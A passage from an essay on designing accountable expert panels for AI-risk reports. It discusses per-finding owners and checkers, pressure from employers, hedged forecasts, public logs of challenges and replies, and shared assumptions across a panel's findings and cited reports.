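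Employers and governments can apply pressure more quietly. The AI tester may work for a company that sells agents, and the security officer for a hospital that doesn't want anyone to discuss its defences. Anderljung and colleagues state that they don't speak for the organisations they belong to. This is useful, but it mainly protects the organisations. A panel could ask each employer to agree in writing, before work starts, not to interfere with its employee's findings. If somebody withdraws later, the statement should show that their row no longer has an owner. Pressure can also come from inside a team. *Considering Contribution Statements* warns that students may feel they have to credit their supervisors with more roles, so the chair should ask junior contributors privately whether their row is accurate.

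Some experts will hedge or decline to serve. A forecaster who must answer for a number may prefer to write that attacks "could" increase, which is almost impossible to refute. The panel can discourage hedging by requiring a probability and an end date. It can also reassure experts that they are vouching only for what they believed on the effective date, as in the mining rule, and that "judgement only" is an acceptable warrant. A few good people will still refuse. If nobody competent will answer for a finding, a minister should know that before relying on it.

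A guarantor can become a scapegoat. If the report is embarrassing, ministers may demand that the chair resign over a mistake in a spreadsheet the chair never promised to check. The statement's wording gives the chair some protection, because it separates failing to reply or make corrections from failing to detect a specialist's error, but it won't stop a politician who is determined to blame the chair.

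The opposite danger is a guarantor in name only. Eminent people are busy, and the mining disclaimers show how readily signers try to narrow what they have promised. It would help to keep a public log of each challenge, the dates of the challenge and the reply, and the outcome. If the log showed twenty challenges and no replies after six months, everyone could see that the chair had broken the promise. The panel also has to fund the work after publication, since a chair with no staff or budget can't do much about a complaint.

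### Limits of the design

A panel can't retract a forecast the way it can retract data. If attacks don't increase by the end of 2028, the panel may still have been right to give the conclusion a probability of 80%, because one in five such forecasts should fail. The panel can still correct the evidence and reasoning behind the forecast, as it did with the incident data, and it should publish the result when the two years are over. A panel that makes many forecasts can then compare its probabilities with how often it was right. To judge this forecast, someone will have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without agents, and reasonable people may disagree about that estimate.

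The statement takes time to prepare. Six rows are manageable, but a long report may contain hundreds of findings. Murray and colleagues ran a full expert study for only one of their nine models because suitable experts were scarce and the process was demanding. A panel could reserve the full table for the conclusions in its executive summary and name only a section owner for the other findings.

The table avoids a common argument because it doesn't divide up credit. In Clement's oil-spill example, the five colleagues' first estimates of their own shares added up to 206%. People can usually agree much faster on who should answer a question about the incident data than on who deserves 30% of a paper.

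The most serious weakness is that several parts may share one mistaken assumption. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. In the hospital example, the tester, the criminologist and the forecaster might all make this assumption. If AI companies are in fact good at blocking criminals, all three findings could be misleading in the same direction, even though a different person checked each one.

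To reduce this risk, every owner could list the assumptions behind their finding, and the lead writer could look for any that appear more than once. Each shared assumption would get its own row, with an owner and a checker. For the assumption about access to agents, the owner might be somebody who studies how well safeguards work, and the checker should come from outside the panel. This wouldn't catch an assumption that seems so obvious that nobody writes it down.

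Assumptions can also spread from one report to another. Malcolm Murray and Vasilios Mavroudis, two of the cyberattack paper's authors, also helped write the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues), Murray as a chapter lead and Mavroudis as a member of the writing group. A panel that cites another report to support a finding should therefore check whether the finding and the report depend on the same people, data or assumptions.
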